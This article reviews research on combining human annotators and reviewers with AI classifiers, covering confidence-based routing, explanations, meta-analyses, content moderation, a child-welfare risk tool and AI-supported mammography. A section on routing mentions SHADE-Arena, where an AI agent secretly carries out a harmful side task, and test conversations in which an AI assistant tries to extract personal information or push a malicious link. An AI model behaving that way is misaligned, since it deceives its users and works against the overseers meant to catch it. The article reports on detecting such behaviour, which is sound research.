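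These simulated annotators had fixed error rates, but real annotators make different mistakes as they learn or tire, and some leave the team. A router trained on one team's mistakes may therefore assign cases badly for the next team. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses settings where the experts change.

### A test on nine kinds of question

Xu and colleagues tested confidence routing on much more varied material, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some questions required specialist scientific knowledge, and others required reading a long story or searching the web. Others involved reading a conversation or a record of an AI assistant's actions and judging whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. They collected answers from 420 crowd workers and from GPT-5-mini, a small model that is well behind the best models of late 2026.

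GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer and the average confidence of the runs that gave it. They left out one source on which the model was right 98.3% of the time, used 634 of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested the routers on the other 952.

People's majority vote was right on 49.9% of the test questions and the model on 68.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or four questions, over the model alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the gain may be due to luck.

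A router that always knew which party to follow would have scored 77.8%. The questions divide as follows:

| Who was right | Questions | Share | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Model only | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| People only | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

The model's confidence was lower when it was wrong, but lowest on questions that people also got wrong. A low threshold therefore sends people mainly questions that are hard for everyone, and a higher one also sends them many that only the model can answer. The router sent people nine of the 85 questions that only they answered correctly. The net gain was four questions, so the router must also have replaced about five of the model's right answers with wrong ones. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have gained only 0.6 points.

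On the 122 test questions that Xu and colleagues selected for low confidence, people's majority vote was right 35.2% of the time and the model was right 37.7% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

The questions about suspicious behaviour look like the best opportunity for routing. They made up 19% of the test questions but 33% of those that only people answered correctly. In SHADE-Arena, one source of these questions, an AI agent does an ordinary task such as organising emails and sometimes secretly carries out a harmful one. People were right on 42.2% of its test questions and the model on 57.8%, but a perfect router would have scored 79.7%.

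Much of this opportunity may be luck, which no router can predict. If two parties guess at random on a yes-or-no question, at least one will be right 75% of the time. If people and the model made independent errors at their SHADE-Arena accuracies, people would be right and the model wrong on about 18% of the questions, not far below the 22% observed. The model's confidence was also no guide across all the questions about suspicious behaviour, since it was about as likely to be higher for a wrong answer as for a right one.

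Xu and colleagues looked for other signals by reading the questions on which people and the model disagreed. On web-search questions, people did better when a single search was enough to find the answer, and the model did better when several facts had to be combined. In conversations with a manipulative assistant, people detected attempts to extract personal information, while the model detected technical threats such as suspicious links. A router could use these differences, but the researchers found them in a small number of questions after seeing the answers and have not yet tested them on new questions.

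A stronger model would probably reduce the number of questions that only people can answer. Expert annotators could increase that number, particularly on the science questions, which crowd workers had little chance of answering correctly.

### Help with the questions the model was unsure about

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people do better on low-confidence questions with help from the model. One group of 46 people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. Another group of 59 saw the question split into parts. The table gives the accuracy of individual answers to the 122 test questions:

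| What people saw | All questions | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers with explanations | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Given the two most likely answers, people scored 0.6 percentage points above the model's 37.7%, a difference of two answers out of 366. Their majority vote beat the model on one question out of 122, so the result is very weak evidence of complementarity.

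About two-thirds of the improvement over unaided people came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points (p = 0.006). The 5.3-point rise on questions the model had answered incorrectly was not significant. Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance, but aided people were no less accurate than unaided people when the model was wrong. The second suggestion was sometimes right when the model's main answer was wrong, although people tended to favour whichever suggestion came first. No group saw the two suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

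For the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and asked people for input on those where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The results varied greatly between sources:

| Type of question | Test questions | People alone | Split into parts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts requiring web search | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
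| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Suspicious behaviour | 17 | 52.9% | 0.0% | 82.4% |

Splitting worked best when each part had an answer that people could look up separately. For example, to find who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born, a person can look up the year and then the winner. People contributed little to the improvement on long stories, because the model sent them only 0.5% of the parts. The final answers were almost entirely the model's own, and they were exactly as accurate as its answers without splitting.

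The method failed on science questions that required people to consider several technical constraints together. In some cases, the model answered every part with high confidence, sent nothing to people, and reached a wrong conclusion. On questions about suspicious behaviour, it usually split up the topic of the conversation and left out the question itself. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model turned this into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

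Neither kind of help made routing more accurate over the full set of 952 questions. The best routing rule scored 69.3% both when people worked unaided and when they saw the two likeliest answers, and 69.2% when they saw questions split into parts.

### When people decide whether the model may answer

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which people chose when an AI could act without their approval. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, chose AI teammates from 16 systems. On some questions, any player or AI could press a buzzer and answer immediately, but the team lost points if the answer was premature and wrong. A team could "mute" an AI it distrusted, which stopped the AI from answering such questions for the rest of the game.

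Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than the researchers estimate they would have earned by leaving them active. The teams achieved 79% of the gain that was possible with perfect foresight. Most mistakes were delays. Teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than the best moment, often after the AI had already lost points.

These players delegated fairly well, but deciding whether to mute an AI is easier than routing individual items. A team only has to judge whether the AI will do more good than harm over the remaining questions, and it can watch the AI's results first. An annotator deciding whether to let a model label a particular post has much less evidence.

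In another part of the game, players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations. When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing between them by the AI's confidence was little better than chance. A router's choice affects the answer only when the players and the AI disagree, so a confidence score can look informative across all the questions and still be of little use for routing.

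### Dividing the work on a single item

A model can also do part of the work on every item. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), the model narrowed down the possible labels and people made the final choice. The 54 crowd workers sorted 79 questions from telephone customers into 21 categories, such as "network complaints". One group saw all the categories in alphabetical order. The other two groups saw the model's five most likely categories, ranked by probability, and could click a button to see the rest.

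| Group | Model's first choice right | Right category in top five | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | 72% |
| Weaker model | 44% | 86% | 79% |
| Stronger model | 59% | 94% | 78% |

Both assisted groups were more accurate than unaided people and than the model's first choices. This is complementarity, although only the gain with the weaker model was statistically significant (p < 0.03, versus p < 0.07 with the stronger model). A short list can help even when its first entry is usually wrong, because the person compares five categories instead of 21. People in all three groups took about nine seconds per question, but those who had to open the full list took much longer.

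The stronger model was 15 points more accurate than the weaker one, but people did no better with it. They accepted 26% of the stronger model's wrong first choices and 11% of the weaker model's, so accepted mistakes made up about half of all errors in the stronger model's group and less than a third in the other. These figures suggest a problem with Desmond and colleagues' conclusion that people did not over-rely on the suggestions.

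Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's confident mistakes made people more suspicious. Alternatively, the stronger model may have already eliminated the obvious mistakes, leaving those that people also find hard to spot. If so, a better model would make fewer errors, but people would find each one harder to catch.

Dividing the work well also depends on which mistakes are easiest to correct. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur the faces. A single missed face can reveal someone's identity, so recall, the share of real faces with a box, matters more than precision, the share of boxes that contain a face. Annotators can delete a false box from a whole sequence of frames with two clicks, but they have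 to draw a missing box and adjust it as the face moves.

The researchers divided 78 professional annotators into three groups, who spent 3,466 hours on the study as a whole. For the first 24 videos, one group worked without a model. Another started with boxes from a high-precision model, which proposed a face only when its confidence was at least 0.8. The third started with boxes from a high-recall model, which used a threshold of 0.01 and then removed duplicates and very short sequences. The table gives F1 scores and working times:

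| Group | Model alone | Final labels | Hours per 30-second video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| High-precision model | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| High-recall model | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

Both assisted groups achieved complementarity. Annotators with the high-recall model started from worse labels, but they reached the same F1 score in 20% less time and found a significantly larger share of the faces. Choosing the model with the better standalone score would therefore have meant choosing the less useful one.

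The accuracy figures may favour the assisted groups. The reference boxes came from an expert-reviewed consensus of the annotators' own work, half of which was assisted. Both models used the same face detector, so the consensus may have been biased towards that detector's box placement. This bias would not explain the time saved or the difference between the two assisted groups.

In early trials, Xu, Lien and Höllerer also marked each suggested box as "certain" or "uncertain". They dropped these labels because screen recordings and comments showed that the labels confused annotators and complicated the task. The benefit in the main study came from giving annotators the kind of mistake they could fix quickly, without explaining why the model had proposed a box.

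### What a router has to know

A highlighted word or a written reason explains the model's label. Even if it showed exactly how likely the label was to be wrong, a router would still need to know whether an annotator would do better on that post. The best evidence of how well an annotator would do is a record of the labels people have given to similar posts without help.

Collecting such a record can be expensive. In the invented set of 1,000 posts, people were 15 points more accurate than the model when its confidence was below 0.6. A sample of 100 such posts would be just enough to detect this difference if people's errors were independent of the model's. Between 0.6 and 0.7, where people were only two points more accurate, detecting the difference would take more than 4,000 posts. Xu and colleagues set separate thresholds for different types of question, using only about 60 to 155 questions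 for each. These small samples may also have limited their gains.

A website without enough human labels could start by sending people the posts on which the model is least confident, then check a sample against reference labels. It should also have people label some high-confidence posts, because otherwise it cannot learn whether people would have caught the model's confident mistakes.

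## Results pooled across many experiments

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect a gain of two or three percentage points. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which gives a more precise estimate of the average effect and lets researchers compare experiments run under different conditions.

Experiments measure performance in different units, so the analyst first converts each result into a standardised effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Suppose unaided annotators label 70% of posts correctly on average, annotators with a model label 75% correctly, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points:

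g = (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5

Hedges' g, written as g, is a measure of effect size that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The analyst averages the effect sizes across experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The true effect probably differs between experiments, so the average may not predict what will happen in any one situation.

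A larger effect size also doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain in accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes two experiments that show this. On the beer reviews, the model's label and confidence score raised accuracy by 7 points, from 82% to 89%. In a task where people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, assistance raised accuracy by about 10 points. But the effect size was 1.19 for the beer reviews and 0.69 for the biographies, because individual scores varied more in the biography experiment.

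### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
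|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, the experiments produced augmentation but not complementarity. The comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone hardly changed when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any single experiment or paper. The estimated gain over unaided people may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

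Complementarity is not rare, even though the average effect is negative. Among 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair did better than both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%). Some of these gains, and some of the losses, were probably too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which conditions changed the result

Vaccaro and colleagues then compared experiments with different features. The effects in this table are for the pair against the better of the two:

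| Feature of the experiment | Effect sizes | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision task | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation task | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
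| Confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

Results differed most according to whether people or the AI were better alone. Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies showed the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

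The losses also have a simpler explanation. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and the more accurate an AI is, the more often a person who disagrees with it is wrong. This doesn't explain why pairs gained when the person was more accurate than the AI, because those gains required the person to accept some of the AI's corrections.

Labelling is a decision task, which Vaccaro and colleagues define as choosing between options or giving a number. For decision tasks, the pooled effect was −0.53 with two possible answers and 0.11 with more than two categories, although the second figure was not significantly different from zero. People may therefore find it harder to improve on a yes-or-no classifier, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including how accurate the AI was.

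Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to give them less attention. The evidence for this advice is weaker than readers might expect from so many experiments. The analysis compared experiments that showed explanations with other experiments that did not, and those with explanations may have used harder tasks or different models. The confidence intervals also include benefits and harms of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or two to three percentage points if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

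### Explanations compared within the same experiment

A better test compares people who saw an explanation with people in the same experiment who saw only the label. Schemmer and colleagues pooled 11 such comparisons, with 999 participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 68, with 7,706 participants. Both analyses covered only classification tasks.

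| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explanation and label against label only | Explanation and label against no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | 27 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

The two estimates of what an explanation adds are almost the same. Only Haag's estimate is statistically significant, because it draws on more data. The two analyses include some of the same articles, so Haag's result is not an independent confirmation.

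The standard deviation of individual accuracy was between 5 and 15 points in most of the groups that Schemmer and colleagues list, so an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.5 to 1.5 points. Assistance as a whole had a much larger effect, so most of the improvement over unaided people seems to come from the label.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but without them the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

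Results also vary widely around the average from one experiment to another. From this variation, Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. An explanation could therefore do substantial good or harm in a particular task, and the average does not show which to expect.

Schemmer and colleagues also report that assistance with explanations helped people with text (an effect of 0.72) but not with tables (0.01). Both figures compare assisted people with unaided people, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanations. The result for tables may also reflect the task rather than the format, because seven of the eight results came from predictions about criminal defendants, which are difficult for people and models alike. The eighth came from Alufaisan and colleagues' census task, where the effect was 0.78.

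### Different things under the name of explanation

The meta-analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues count confidence scores as explanations, while Haag treats a label with a confidence score as unexplained. If confidence scores help people, Haag's choice lowers the pooled estimate of how much explanations help.

Haag compared three types of explanation. Explanations that show which features mattered, such as highlighted words and heatmaps, had an effect of 0.11. Similar examples had an effect of 0.07, and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the item that would alter the label, had an effect of −0.02. The differences between the types were not significant. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type can help in one experiment and not in another.

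The effect of an explanation plausibly depends on whether people can check it, given the experiments on images, where heatmaps were easier to check on circuit boards than on chest X-rays. Grouping explanations this way, as Fok and Weld did, might reveal larger differences.

Pooling average accuracy can also hide opposite effects. In Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, for example, explanations raised accuracy when the model's label was right and lowered it when the label was wrong. How far these effects cancel out depends on how often the model is wrong, which researchers often decide when they choose the items. A pooled effect near zero could therefore mean that explanations have no effect, or that they make people agree with the model more in experiments where the resulting gains and losses in accuracy happen to cancel out.

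### Experiments with generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis appeared before July 2023, so few of them involved language models. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released AutoAnalysis, a meta-analysis limited to generative AI. Language-model agents find and select the papers, extract the figures, and repeat the process as new papers appear.

The results closely resemble the earlier ones. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone, with a pooled effect of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but this figure comes from the small share of experiments that also tested the AI alone. In the 2024 analysis, the same comparison had risen from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which looked like possible progress, but the newer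 experiments do not continue that trend.

AutoAnalysis also suggests that explanations help, since the gain over unaided people was larger in experiments where the AI gave one (p = 0.002). But this again compares different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They regard the finding, which concerns augmentation rather than complementarity, as a hypothesis for future experiments.

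Dividing the work between people and AI has more support. Experiments that did this showed larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.005) and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance. One of them used a router that sent images to people when it predicted they would do better than the model. Accuracy with the router was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. The new finding has the same weaknesses as the one about explanations, but it is consistent with Jain and colleagues' controlled comparison, in which routing beat the AI alone.

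These figures are only a rough guide to labelling, because AutoAnalysis combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, and many of its experiments involve creating content. The software agents may also have made errors. When Vaccaro and colleagues had a different company's model check samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after reading the full text. It found no wrong figures in the extracted data, but two language models can make the same mistake.

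### Which error is more common

None of these meta-analyses counts over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Many papers on individual experiments emphasise over-reliance. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, for example, people were right only 35% of the time when GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong.

Other experiments found more under-reliance. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of a team's two AIs agreed with the team's wrong first answer. In Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies, radiologists reading knee scans showed far more under-reliance, but endoscopists looking for colorectal lesions showed more over-reliance.

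Some of this disagreement comes from counting errors without counting the opportunities to make them. Suppose an annotator and a model disagree about 100 posts, and the model is right about 80 of them. If she rejects 25% of its correct labels and accepts 60% of its wrong ones, she makes 20 errors through under-reliance and 12 through over-reliance. She makes more errors through under-reliance, but she is more than twice as likely to make an error when the model is wrong. As models improve, under-reliance could become the more common error even if people get no better at spotting mistakes.

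The amount of over-reliance measured also depends on the definition. The endoscopists' decisions contain 540 cases under the narrow definition and 1,666 under the older one, which also counts shared errors.

The 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use different definitions and report mixed results. By the studies' own measures, attempts to improve people's reliance on AI succeeded in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, who may make different errors from experienced annotators.

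Researchers could pool the two errors if each experiment reported counts of the eight patterns that Campagner and colleagues describe. These counts give the number of errors and the number of opportunities for them under either definition. Many experiments can't supply them because they show the label from the start, without recording a first answer. Asking for a first answer, however, may change how people use the label.

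## Human review of classifiers in real use

Most of the experiments described so far used crowd workers, and the researchers often set the model's error rate. People who review a classifier's output for a living know the task better, and their mistakes can harm someone. They may also have information that the model lacks, such as what a caller said on the phone. Studies of their work can show whether they catch the classifier's mistakes.

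Workplace studies of human review rarely isolate the effect of explanations, because all reviewers usually see the same screen. To measure it, researchers have to provide explanations for some decisions and not for others. Workplace records also seldom include the label a reviewer would have chosen without the classifier, which makes over-reliance hard to measure.

### Moderators at Snapchat

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) varied the explanations shown to 25 professional Snapchat moderators, who judged whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the rule that the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with tagged phrases. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three conditions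 varied between moderators.

| What moderators saw with the post | Average change in time per post | Moderators faster | No clear change | Moderators slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tagged phrases | −1.34 seconds (p < 0.001) | 9 | 13 | 3 |

Moderators spent about 18 seconds on each post, and the tagged phrases saved 7.4% of that time, which would be about 370 hours per million posts. The policy rule saved no time, probably because experienced moderators already knew it. In a survey afterwards, 60% said they had used the tags consistently, but only 8% said the same of the rule.

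Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The moderators made 20,000 decisions in each condition, so the experiment could probably have detected an overall change of one or two percentage points. Explanations also did not make them less accurate on harmless posts, where the explanation supported a wrong label. But in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, wrong explanations made crowd workers much less accurate. The moderators' knowledge of the rules may explain the difference, but Calabrese and colleagues did not test crowd workers on the same posts.

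The accuracy figures are less reliable than the timings because the reference labels came from crowd workers, whereas platforms normally treat their moderators' decisions as correct. Without explanations, individual moderators agreed with the reference labels on 73% to 92% of posts. According to those labels, 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a classifier that flagged every post would have scored 90%. Some moderators scored lower than that, but some of their supposed mistakes may have been correct readings of Snapchat's policy.

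Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations from tags in an existing dataset, not from a working model, and deliberately made some of them wrong, so that 80% of the posts had correct explanations. They did this because the best published model for producing such tags had an F1 score of only 53%. A platform that used that model might save less time, and its moderators might learn to ignore the tags.

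The moderators also needed time to get used to the posts, which 48% of them said differed from their usual work. All three who were slower with tagged phrases had seen that condition first, so the average time saving might be larger once moderators are used to the material. However, they knew the researchers were timing them and may have worked faster than usual.

### Choosing in advance where a model may act

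Even with faster decisions, moderators have to read every post. The keyword rule that Lai and colleagues proposed avoids this by letting the model report toxic comments on its own if they contain a keyword that people approved in advance. However, the researchers tested the rule on 240 crowd workers, so their results are only indirect evidence about real moderation.

Each person searched one of two collections of old comments, then chose at least ten keywords. One collection came from Wikipedia and resembled the model's training data. The other came from Reddit, where the model was much less reliable. A comparison group had no model and wrote ordinary filters, which report every comment containing a keyword.

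The researchers mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both collections, people's keywords made the system more precise than the model alone (p < 0.001). The system was also more precise than the ordinary filters on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, so Reddit moderators would have gained no precision by adding the model to their filters.

Precision does not count the toxic comments that the keywords miss. Lai and colleagues also subtracted the number of harmless comments reported from the number of toxic comments reported, and on Wikipedia the keyword-and-model system also scored higher than ordinary filters on this measure. Neither measure is joint accuracy, so the results do not establish complementarity as researchers usually measure it for labelling.

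Explanations helped people write rules faster but did not improve the rules. One group saw highlighted words in each comment, and another also saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. People with the list wrote more rules per minute than people who saw only the model's labels (p = 0.031), but on Reddit their rules were less precise as a set (p = 0.028).

Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common words that were poor signs of abuse. Their example is a swear word that usually signalled an attack in Wikipedia comments but also appeared in many harmless Reddit comments. That word can't explain the difference, because 58.6% of people chose it both with the list and with labels alone, but other words on the list may have had this effect. A list of influential words shows what a model uses, but not whether its labels are right when those words appear.

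### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault to study how experienced staff responded to wrong model output in real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, a model used county records on the children and adults involved to give the workers a risk score from 1 to 20.

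The score reflected either the risk that the county would remove a child from the home or the risk that someone would report the family again, whichever was higher. When the score for removal reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case.

The fault made some database searches wrongly return zero, so the model calculated risk from incomplete information. Most scores were still close to the correct values, but others were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with corrected scores, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

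The tool influenced the workers. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they did not always follow it. They investigated only 66% of the cases that carried the label on screen, and 57% of those where the label was there by mistake.

Workers adjusted for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They adjusted much less for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

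The workers had three advantages over the model. They had information from the call, which the model did not use. They could look up the family's records, where the correct information still appeared. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers could often identify wrong scores, but the figures don't show that workers recognised them as wrong. Someone who judged every case from the call and the records, without looking at the score, would also investigate more of the families whose scores were too low. Alufaisan and colleagues' finding that people agreed with a model more often when it was right has the same weakness. Still, whether or not the workers recognised the errors, their judgement limited the damage from the fault.

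The corrected score is only the model's estimate of risk, so it can't establish whether the workers' decisions were right. The investigations provide a more independent check. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The extra investigations therefore seem to have found families in need of help. But calls that workers closed have no comparable outcome, so nobody can calculate joint accuracy or tell whether the workers would have improved on a correctly functioning model.

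Experiments that hold the model's accuracy constant do not measure how well human review protects against system failures. A reviewer who usually adds little may be valuable when a database fails, provided that she has another source of information. A moderator who sees only the same post as the classifier has less independent information. The protection may also weaken as staff change, because workers who join after a tool is introduced may never learn to decide without it.

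The tool showed neither an explanation nor the values used to calculate the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information might have helped workers notice the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the original records. Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment makes the second possibility plausible, since participants were less likely to open all the available documents when they saw an explanation. A screen that listed the model's inputs beside the current records might avoid this problem, because a false zero would be easy to see.

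### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme provides much stronger evidence about a complete system, because researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. For women screened with AI, the software gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

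Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results for 105,915 women, about half in each group, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial. An expert panel summarises that analysis in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

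| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The programme also detected more cancers, with no measurable increase in false alarms.

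An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not establish that AI lowered the rate. Gommers and colleagues had set out to establish that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more, and they did so because the upper limit of the interval is below 20%.

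The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had about 75 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the gain came from cancers that might not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Earlier treatment may help some of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is likely because most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

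MASAI combined routing with marks on the images, and no group received only one of the two. Routing never gave an examination more readers than it would have had in standard screening, so extra readings can't explain the extra detections. The marks may have shown radiologists what they would have missed. But radiologists might also have looked harder at examinations they knew were high-risk, or concentrated better because they had fewer to read.

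Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that AI can help even if radiologists don't see its output while reading. Two radiologists and the AI assessed each examination separately, and the AI could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. Because this approach added a reader instead of saving work, the study does not show how much of MASAI's benefit came from routing.

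MASAI also had no group in which the AI made the final decision alone, so its results show an advantage over two radiologists without AI, but not complementarity. That comparison may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the whole system, but it doesn't show whether the marks are worth keeping.

### What European law asks of reviewers

Many laws rely on human review as a safeguard without requiring a trial of this kind. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

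- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of available interpretation tools;
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Both dates reflect amendments made in July 2026. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

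Article 14 concerns what reviewers are able to do and sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must catch. It mentions interpretation tools as an example of help but does not require an explanation of every label. A company could therefore formally meet these requirements with reviewers who rarely improve on the model.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents, including some on the Allegheny tool. He concludes from existing research that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these documents call for. He argues that the promise of human review makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

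Some of the experiments support Green's doubts about awareness. Jain and colleagues warned every assisted group that the AI could be wrong, but when it was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate than unaided people. The warnings may have helped a little, since there was no unwarned assisted group to compare against, but they clearly did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

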